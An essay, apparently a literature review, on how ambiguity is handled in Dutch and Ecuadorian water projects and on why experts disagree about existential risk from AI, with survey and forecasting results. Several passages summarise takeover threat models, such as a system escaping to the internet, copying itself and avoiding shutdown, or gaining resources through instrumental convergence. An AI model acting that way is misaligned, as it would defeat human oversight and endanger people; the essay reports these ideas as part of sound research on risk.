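Many researchers in this literature claim that more information does not reduce ambiguity. Van den Hoek and colleagues start their 2014 paper by calling information-gathering "unfit" to resolve it. But they go on to argue that because uncertainties are connected, filling gaps in knowledge might help with an ambiguity further down the cascade. The drinking-water case supports their later argument.

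Two other disputes at the Oyster Dam help show where information makes a difference. Both concerned the worms and other small creatures that live in the tidal flat. Everyone accepted that the sand would kill most of those it covered. A local environmental group found this unacceptable, but it mistakenly believed the project would bury the entire flat. The plan was to cover only half. After long discussions with the project team, the group dropped its opposition. Correcting the mistake probably played a large part, though the team also promised to monitor how quickly the creatures recovered.

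An organisation of amateur fishermen wanted the same worms as bait, which is free on the flat but expensive in shops. A large deposit of sand would probably mean much less bait for the first five years. The organisation argued that its permit for the flat entitled it to another place to dig. The project team helped look for alternatives but disagreed about the permit, because the government could withdraw it for water management and safety reasons. With a better forecast of the worms' recovery, both sides would have known how long the shortage might last, but the forecast would not have settled what the permit entitled the fishermen to.

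Research can also prolong a dispute. Van den Hoek mentions that final decisions on extending Rotterdam's harbour came very late, partly because of lengthy consultations about silt, nutrients and wildlife in the Wadden Sea. So the general claim is too strong, but a study does help when someone's position depends on the answer and that person is prepared to act on it. The water supplier met both conditions.

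Craps and Brugnach take a more radical view of research. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they write that people should accept a finding as true for the time being because an institution reached it by agreed rules, not because it corresponds to an objective world. This may explain why people trust one study and reject another. It may also matter that the water supplier itself had asked for the groundwater research. But how the groundwater moved did not depend on whether anyone had approved the method of studying it.

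### Who got a say in the design

Some critics of the Sand Engine got neither a study nor a negotiation. Local residents, supported by one of the large parties in the Dutch parliament, formed a committee called "Stop the Sand Engine". They feared dangerous currents and old ammunition, some of which fishermen had dumped close to shore after the Second World War when they should have taken it to sites 18 kilometres out. The project team agreed that conditions in the water were unpredictable, but thought that a swimming ban, trained lifeguards and grids on the dredging ships would keep visitors safe. The residents believed that accidents were certain and, according to the team, declined invitations to discuss the project. The responsible ministry eventually overruled them.

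In April 2012, lifeguards reported fast and potentially dangerous currents in a channel beside the new sand. The authorities closed the channel with a small stone dam, although advisers had warned them not to use stones and preferred to leave the sand alone. Conditions seemed good in July, so the authorities lifted the swimming ban. On one weekend in August, lifeguards carried out about 80 rescues, and one person died of a heart attack. The authorities reinstated the ban at once. Van den Hoek's thesis describes the dispute over safety as solved, but the residents had not changed their minds, and that summer's events gave them some reason to keep their view.

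Van den Hoek concludes that the parties' power mainly determined how the projects handled each ambiguity. The outcomes of four disputes fit this conclusion fairly well.

| Critic | What it feared | Its leverage | What the project did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supplier | Polluted drinking water | The project needed its cooperation | Commissioned a study, then negotiated | A pumping station and a modified beach |
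| Oyster growers | Sand on their oyster beds | Media, politicians and a possible appeal | Negotiated | A new design, with monitoring |
| Environmental group | The death of creatures in the tidal flat | A possible appeal | Explained the plan and discussed it | The group dropped its opposition |
| Residents' committee | Dangerous currents and ammunition | Support from one large party | Offered talks, after which the ministry overruled it | The project went ahead and the committee was not convinced |

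Power may be only part of the explanation. The residents wanted to stop the Sand Engine, while the water supplier wanted it to be safe for drinking water, and it is easier to negotiate over a change to a project than over whether it should exist. The project also had unusually strong support. A coalition of several government bodies backed it, and one interviewee recalled that "the lights were always on green".

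Van den Hoek thinks the Sand Engine went ahead despite uncertainty because it had this coalition's support and was a pilot project. Its goals were so vague that almost any outcome could count as a success. For instance, it promised new opportunities for recreation without specifying what kind or for how many people. An ordinary project with fixed targets and weaker backing might not have survived the same disputes, however well its managers negotiated.

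### Connecting frames in Ecuador

The closest case to dialogical learning is the river project in southern Ecuador that Dewulf and Bouwen studied, where organisers brought people with different frames together in a series of workshops. None of the Dutch disputes is a clear example.

Some of the framing happened before anyone met. The original proposal covered the whole Paute catchment and treated sediment as the main problem. The owners of the hydroelectric plant, whose dam produced about 60 percent of Ecuador's electricity, had helped prepare the proposal and were willing to contribute extra money. A smaller project in the Tabacay catchment, part of the Paute, put drinking water first, and the city and its water company were paying for it.

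For the Tabacay project, engineers drew up a list of technical problems, and another team compiled a list from interviews with local organisations. The first problem on the engineers' list was a loss of "water regulation capacity" in the highlands, which none of the interviewees had mentioned. The organisers renamed this problem "agriculture in the higher areas", so that it referred to something people did and could recognise.

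At the first workshop, the engineers' coordinator explained that highland soils absorb rain and release it slowly, which keeps the river flowing steadily, and that ploughing destroys this ability. A representative of a rural community then said that people there were worried about outsiders who were fraudulently settling on the community's high ground, burning the vegetation and farming a thin layer of soil. An environmental organisation put the soil's capacity to retain water at 80 percent under natural vegetation, about 35 percent under planted pines and less than 30 percent in damaged soil.

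The water company's representative, who admitted knowing nothing about soils, welcomed the figures. Without them, a layperson could only take the experts' word that the problem was serious. The coordinator agreed to try to estimate how far the river's minimum flow could fall. More information helped here, but only once the participants had connected the engineers' problem to things they cared about, such as the city's water and the community's land.

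The workshop also changed what counted as part of the problem. The engineers had left air pollution from a cement plant off the final list because they did not consider it a water issue. One participant pointed out that the dust was driving people out of the lower valley and into the highlands, where their farming damaged the soil. The pollution therefore affected the river. An engineer measuring only water and sediment would probably have missed this connection.

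The workshops contributed to a management plan and led to a permanent council for the catchment. But most participants in the discussion that Dewulf and Bouwen analysed were professionals, and the workshops could not change some technical designs that the project had already promised. Dewulf and Bouwen examine the first workshop closely and the later ones only briefly. Their study ends with the creation of the council, so it does not show whether people farmed differently afterwards or whether the river improved. A later article, *Fragmentation and connection of frames in collaborative water governance* (2011), again emphasises face-to-face dialogue and the difficulty of connecting experts' frames with other people's, but it covers the same catchments, so it does not add an independent case.

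### Producing knowledge together

The Ecuadorian workshops resemble what Brugnach and Ingram recommend, which is that people with different kinds of knowledge help frame the questions, collect the data and draw the conclusions. Agencies normally ask them to comment on a finished report instead. The participants do not have to agree on what the problem is, as long as they find a solution they can all accept. Van den Hoek cites a similar idea from organisational research, "equifinal meaning", in which people interpret a situation differently but their interpretations lead to the same action. The agreement with the oyster growers fits this description.

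Brugnach and Ingram describe three conditions for such work. The participants have to recognise that they need one another. They also need some trust, which a leader can encourage by setting ground rules, having people meet in person and making sure everyone is treated fairly. And they need room to make decisions together. If they lack it, the leader may have to change who is in the group or how it works, or give it something concrete to work on, such as a model or a scenario. Ideally the leader has no stake in the outcome and no formal authority over the participants.

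The Dutch cases offer some support for the first condition. The water supplier and the project team needed each other, and in practice the oyster growers and their project team did too. The ministry did not need the residents. But neither Dutch project had a neutral leader. The team that wanted to build the Sand Engine was also inviting its opponents to talk, so it is not very surprising that people who wanted to stop the project stayed away. An outside mediator might have had more success. The oyster growers' absence shows that early invitations alone are not enough, although inviting the water supplier earlier would at least have left more time for the groundwater study.

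Brugnach and Ingram based their advice on theory and other people's research, and did not test it in a project of their own. They acknowledge that collaborative processes "are not magic bullets" and that polarisation can make dialogue and negotiation impossible. *Uncertainty management strategies*, an article that classifies ways of dealing with uncertainty, notes that relatively few researchers had collected data on how environmental managers do this in practice.

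There is therefore very little evidence on which strategy works best. Most of it comes from a few case studies by researchers who often worked together and had helped develop the idea of ambiguity they were applying. None of the case studies compares similar disputes that managers handled differently, and most of the projects used several strategies at once, so it is hard to say which ones helped. Both Dutch projects were pilots with government backing, and both were completed. To find out whether negotiation helped, researchers would also have to study projects that failed, some of which may have involved just as much negotiation.

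## Do experts who disagree about existential risk from AI disagree about facts?

Experts give very different estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) mentions the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Unlike the farmer and the ecologist in the Guadiana basin, who could both be right, Yampolskiy and LeCun are answering the same question, so their estimates can't both be good.

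A dispute about what will happen is empirical, but knowing this doesn't explain why the experts' estimates are so far apart. They may disagree about what AI systems can do today, or they may agree about that and expect different consequences.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points where experts' arguments diverge. They used nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives.

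Large language models did most of the reading. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, combined their summaries. The same models then extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises that supported them. Guests often leave a premise unstated, so the models added any premises an argument needed to make sense. They classified 42.5 percent of the premises about values as implicit, compared with about 9 percent of those about current facts.

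For each of three topics, Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, whether or not the two guests had ever met. They asked the models whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and counted a contradiction if the answer was no. On existential risk, 82.0 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 36.9 percent on jobs and 25.7 percent on human relationships. The paper calls this last topic "S-risk", for social relationships, but in other writing about AI the term usually means the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

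For the pairs that did contradict each other, the models identified the premises that clashed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. Koçak and colleagues distinguished five types of premise, and compared how often each type caused a root disagreement with how often it appeared in the arguments at all. These are the results for existential risk:

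| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
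| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | about 5% | about 4% |

About 85 percent of the root disagreements are about causes, forecasts or current facts, which are all empirical matters in the broad sense. So the experts mostly disagree about facts, but less about the present than about how AI affects the world and what it will do next. Current facts are the most common type of premise, but they account for only half as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest.

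The argument about jobs is similar, and forecasts alone account for 47.8 percent of its roots. Many optimists expect AI to create new jobs as earlier technologies did, while some pessimists think this won't happen again because AI can also do mental work.

Values and definitions seem to matter more in the argument about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes a chatbot companion, told Fridman that 80 percent of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, in his own interview, valued human company more, without questioning measurements of this kind. But this part of the study is small, so the greater role of values and definitions could be due to chance.

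Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries. In an early version, one or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments the models had extracted. In June 2026, after improvements, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. However, they compared the arguments with the summaries rather than the original interviews. They also did not check the later step on which the percentages in the table depend, in which the models decided which premises clashed and why.

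### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and Yampolskiy as their main example. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine.

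The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malevolent people.
- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks that many groups will build AI at once, so that good systems can be used against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that extinction allows no second chance.
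- **A factual claim.** LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy's point about second chances suggests that this history is no guide to a risk nobody could recover from.

The other four disagreements follow from the forecast. One is about whether better AI is also safer. LeCun says it is, just as a better turbojet is a safer one, while Yampolskiy argues that a system able to rewrite itself can escape any guarantee about its behaviour.

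Koçak and colleagues note that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they describe the three roots of their disagreement as specific questions that people could research. This is convincing for the forecast. It is less convincing for the factual claim, because it could be true both that countermeasures followed every past breakthrough and that extinction would allow no second chance. Here the two men disagree about whether the history is relevant, which more historical evidence won't settle.

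Their conclusions are also less directly opposed than they look, because LeCun's is about whether people can manage the risk and Yampolskiy's is about whether anyone can rule it out. An engineer can consistently say that a dam is safe enough to live below and that nobody could guarantee its safety forever. LeCun and Yampolskiy certainly disagree about the facts as well, or their estimates would not be 99 points apart. But some of the gap between their arguments comes from different standards of safety, which the models didn't include as a disagreement.

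A second pair is similar. Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable and self-contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, describes a scenario in which a system finds security flaws, escapes to the internet and improves itself unobserved. The models classed one of the two root disagreements as factual and the other as causal. Koçak and colleagues say the dispute is partly about what kinds of claims count as evidence, and acknowledge that their five types don't include a separate one for such disagreements.

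### Two months of organised argument

In April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which forecasters with opposing views on AI risk had to answer each other and work together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, made up of two experts and nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions). The other 11, the "concerned" participants, were all experts, whom the researchers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the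 median concerned participant spent 31.

Their estimates all used the researchers' definition of an existential catastrophe, which was human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a world population below 1 million or an annual world economy below $1 trillion.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
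| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics barely changed their forecasts after two months of argument, and many of the participants who changed theirs gave reasons other than the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to the risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the arguments had so little effect.

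The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so this crux explained only about 5 percent of their disagreement.

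A worked example in the report shows why even a good question may change a forecast so little. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event happens, the forecast will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. The probability-weighted average is still 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The event would be very informative, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it won't happen, which would leave the forecaster slightly more worried.

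The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, research that resolved one group's uncertainties would often not persuade the other. The budget officer and the ombudsman had the same difficulty, but they were asking different questions, while these forecasters were all estimating the same probability.

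Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave fairly similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread more evenly over the whole period. The sceptics were also more worried than their 0.12 percent estimate suggests. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

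### How experts' forecasts have changed since

The adversarial collaboration can't show how divided experts are in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. The forecasting record so far doesn't show which side to trust either. The project followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

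In 2025, the institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A good deal of uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts all agreed.

The experts and superforecasters on this panel are no longer far apart on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from people who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89,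 which halved the gap. Both groups also gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The next round of the survey was the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters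 would lead governments to act in time.

Surveys like these have weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias, anchoring on a suggested number, and framing effects of the kind Tversky and Kahneman found. Respondents may also be answering a slightly different question from the one readers have in mind. For example, predicting that most of a panel will agree that AGI exists is not quite the same as predicting that it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed correcting after a reader found an error involving a similarly framed question.

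### Tools and agents

Two months of argument changed the forecasts little, so they may depend on something more general than particular claims. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

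This last difference may not be a matter of worldview. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that people who predict a break with history need a theory to explain it, while their opponents can point to the past. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same people also trust long arguments about other subjects, which is one of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues would like to study.

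Field found a related division in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Those who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who thought that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

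The survey is better evidence that these beliefs are related than that experts divide into two camps. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents gave an average of 3.50 to the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 3.36 to the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. Both averages are above the midpoint, though the two statements seem hard to reconcile. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

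Field suggests that some sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the research. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find an idea implausible have little reason to read about it.

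Other evidence counts against this explanation. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and none clearly changed their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project and understood the other side's case, and their views hardly changed either.

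### Two views of the same next few years

Two widely read publications from April 2025 spell out such outlooks. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will spread gradually through the economy, even if its abilities grow quickly.

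In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, authors from both sides agreed that AI would soon match experts on most existing tests and that nobody had solved alignment. They also agreed that "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply) would probably not arrive before 2029. Both sides thought that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems and that developers should be more open about safety.

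Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed "wildly" with *AI 2027* about the longer term. At that point, three of its authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved their forecasts slightly earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

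In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence. The *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a detailed scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview. The two sides also disagree about which questions are central to the dispute. For Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this in their essay, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology.

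Sometimes the two sides understand the same sentence differently. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect that evolution made human brains as good at forecasting as a brain could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor used human ability to mean what teams of people can do with training, data and computers, not the limits of an unaided brain, so a contest between an AI and a person without tools would not test their prediction.

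### Do these outlooks steer forecasts?

These outlooks resemble frames in some ways. Someone who sees AI as a new technology will look to electricity and the internet for guidance, while someone who sees it as a new species will think of the mammoth. Each comparison emphasizes some facts, leaves others out, and suggests a different solution, such as managing how people use AI or preventing anyone from building an AI they can't control. No measurement of today's systems can show which comparison is right. Introducing a small survey of experts and superforecasters, METR (2025) noted that people disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply.

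But events will count heavily against some of these forecasts, because humanity will either survive this century or become extinct during it. That isn't true of the frames in the Guadiana basin. So the outlooks are probably closer to very general beliefs about how the world works, which are true or false even though they are hard to test quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly treat their own view this way. They write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

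Some parts of the dispute are less factual. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that the *AI 2027* side rejects. Three are mainly empirical: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people can control AI without aligning it. A fourth, that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible, is partly about definitions. The last two, as their opponents describe them, are that we should give low priority to "speculative" risks and should not prepare for risks that are too remote. Two people who gave the same probability of disaster could still disagree about these two claims, because they are about which possibilities belong in a plan.

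There is also no direct proof that the outlooks cause the forecasts. Someone might first become worried about AI and then find the comparison with a new species convincing. Friends and colleagues may influence both. One of the more informative cruxes in the adversarial collaboration was whether a participant's peers would change their minds. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change people's outlooks and see whether their forecasts changed too. Field's short texts had too little effect to show this.

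### People who are asking something else

Nearly all of this evidence comes from methods that compare people's beliefs about a single proposition, which can't detect a clash between people who are asking different questions. The adversarial collaboration included only people who had agreed to estimate one probability, and disagreements about a probability are likely to be about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their finding that the disputes are not mainly moral, but its central question gave participants little opportunity to express differences in values.

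The study's method removes clashes of frames early. The models excluded any pair of conclusions that one person could hold together, as well as pairs that differed in emphasis or made parallel arguments about separate matters. This removed 18 percent of the pairs on existential risk, 63 percent on jobs and 74 percent on relationships. Many of these may have been complementary views with nothing in dispute, but others may have come from people who disagreed about what the problem was. The finding that values and definitions account for about 15 percent of the root disagreements on existential risk applies only to the pairs that remained.

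One pair passed the first check but not the second, so it doesn't count towards the percentages for any type of disagreement. The economist Paul Krugman said that automation today is no different in kind from earlier shifts. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as the loss of jobs. The models first classified these conclusions as incompatible, but then found no conflicting premises. Krugman was discussing how fast jobs are disappearing, while Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention.

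Ng's complaint is part of the wider dispute over which AI risks deserve priority, and it also appears in Field's survey. When asked about the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That person could have agreed on Field's five-point scale that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so could someone who had studied the arguments that AI could cause extinction and found them weak.

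## Are present harms and existential risk rival framings of one problem?

The survey respondent who named corporations as the most pressing risk took a side in an argument that has divided AI researchers for years. Many people in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, while many in AI safety try to prevent a future system from escaping human control or helping someone kill huge numbers of people. Both groups want AI to do less damage, but each often thinks the other is working on the wrong problem.

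### What each side fears

People who put present harms first take harm to mean discrimination, surveillance, exploitation or decisions that nobody can challenge, and they see it as falling on particular groups. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives documented examples, including a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients and language models with a covert prejudice against speakers of certain dialects. On this view, the harm comes from how organisations build and use a system as well as from the model, so companies and governments should act now, for instance by introducing audits and rights of appeal and by giving the people affected a say in the design.

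Silva and Oduro also argue, more broadly, that what racism has done to Black people is itself a catastrophe, and that researchers who classify it as "bias" have already decided whose suffering counts. They follow the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity.

For people who put existential risk first, harm means extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and it falls on everybody. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the usual argument, which owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Whatever the goal, the system would have reason to gain resources and stay in operation, a tendency called instrumental convergence, and people might be unable to stop it. *Examining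 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes another route to catastrophe, in which somebody uses AI to make a weapon such as an unusually deadly virus.

Human extinction has never happened, so the evidence consists of theoretical arguments, forecasts and tests of today's systems for early signs of danger. Action has to come before the harm because there may be no second chance. It would fall mainly to AI developers and to governments working together, perhaps through controls like those on nuclear weapons. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

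The two descriptions of the danger do not contradict each other. A hospital may be using a discriminatory algorithm today while a laboratory builds a system that will escape control in 2040. The two sides disagree about what to do first and how much the other side's work is worth.

### How little the two fields discuss each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how often researchers discuss this conflict in their papers. They collected 3,555 papers that appeared by July 2025. Of these, 1,775 were ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

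A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly a paper discussed the other field's positions, from never mentioning the field (1) to making it the central topic (4). The integration score measured how far a paper combined the concerns of both fields, from staying within a single field (1) to building a joint framework (4). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

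| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers account for 26 of the 32 confrontations, and safety papers for 38 of the 59 attempts at bridging.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had not initially placed in the disengagement group. At first their scores matched the model's rather poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also means the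 later figures are not an independent check. The three small groups could easily be somewhat larger or smaller, though only a very large error would change the main result.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores don't measure whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on making an image classifier resistant to noise has no particular reason to discuss extinction or racism. The 95.4 percent figure is therefore compatible with hostility, indifference, or an ordinary division of labour.

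When the fields do overlap, the topic is often how to give AI systems human values. Some papers use a safety technique to explore whose values a system should follow. Others argue that no one could combine conflicting values into a single target.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked instead at who works with whom. They found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent stayed within one field. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected through at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

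The gap between the fields is real but not enormous. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that contact between them depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the field labels were random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence has little to do with the divide. About half of the 4,564 authors had also used keywords from both fields, and people can read each other's work without writing a paper together.

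For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of the papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Harm to people or social groups came up in 78 percent of the ethics papers but in only 11 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. This fits the complaint that safety researchers neglect present harms, but concern about future catastrophes doesn't seem to explain the neglect. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

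The figure of 28 probably understates how much work aims at preventing catastrophe. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears, and some researchers may study interpretability because they fear that AI will escape control. The labels are also imperfect. A second model's labels matched the originals fairly well on which papers mention social harm (a kappa of 0.70), but less well on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to count at all (0.46). Even so, most published safety papers seem to be about how models behave, rather than about injustice or catastrophe, so comparing the two fields is not the same as comparing the two positions.

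### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the focus on existential risk most often complain that it distracts people from present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can test it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a strong version of the claim, arguing that talk of extinction diverts funding and policymakers' attention from present harms and leads the public to accept those harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

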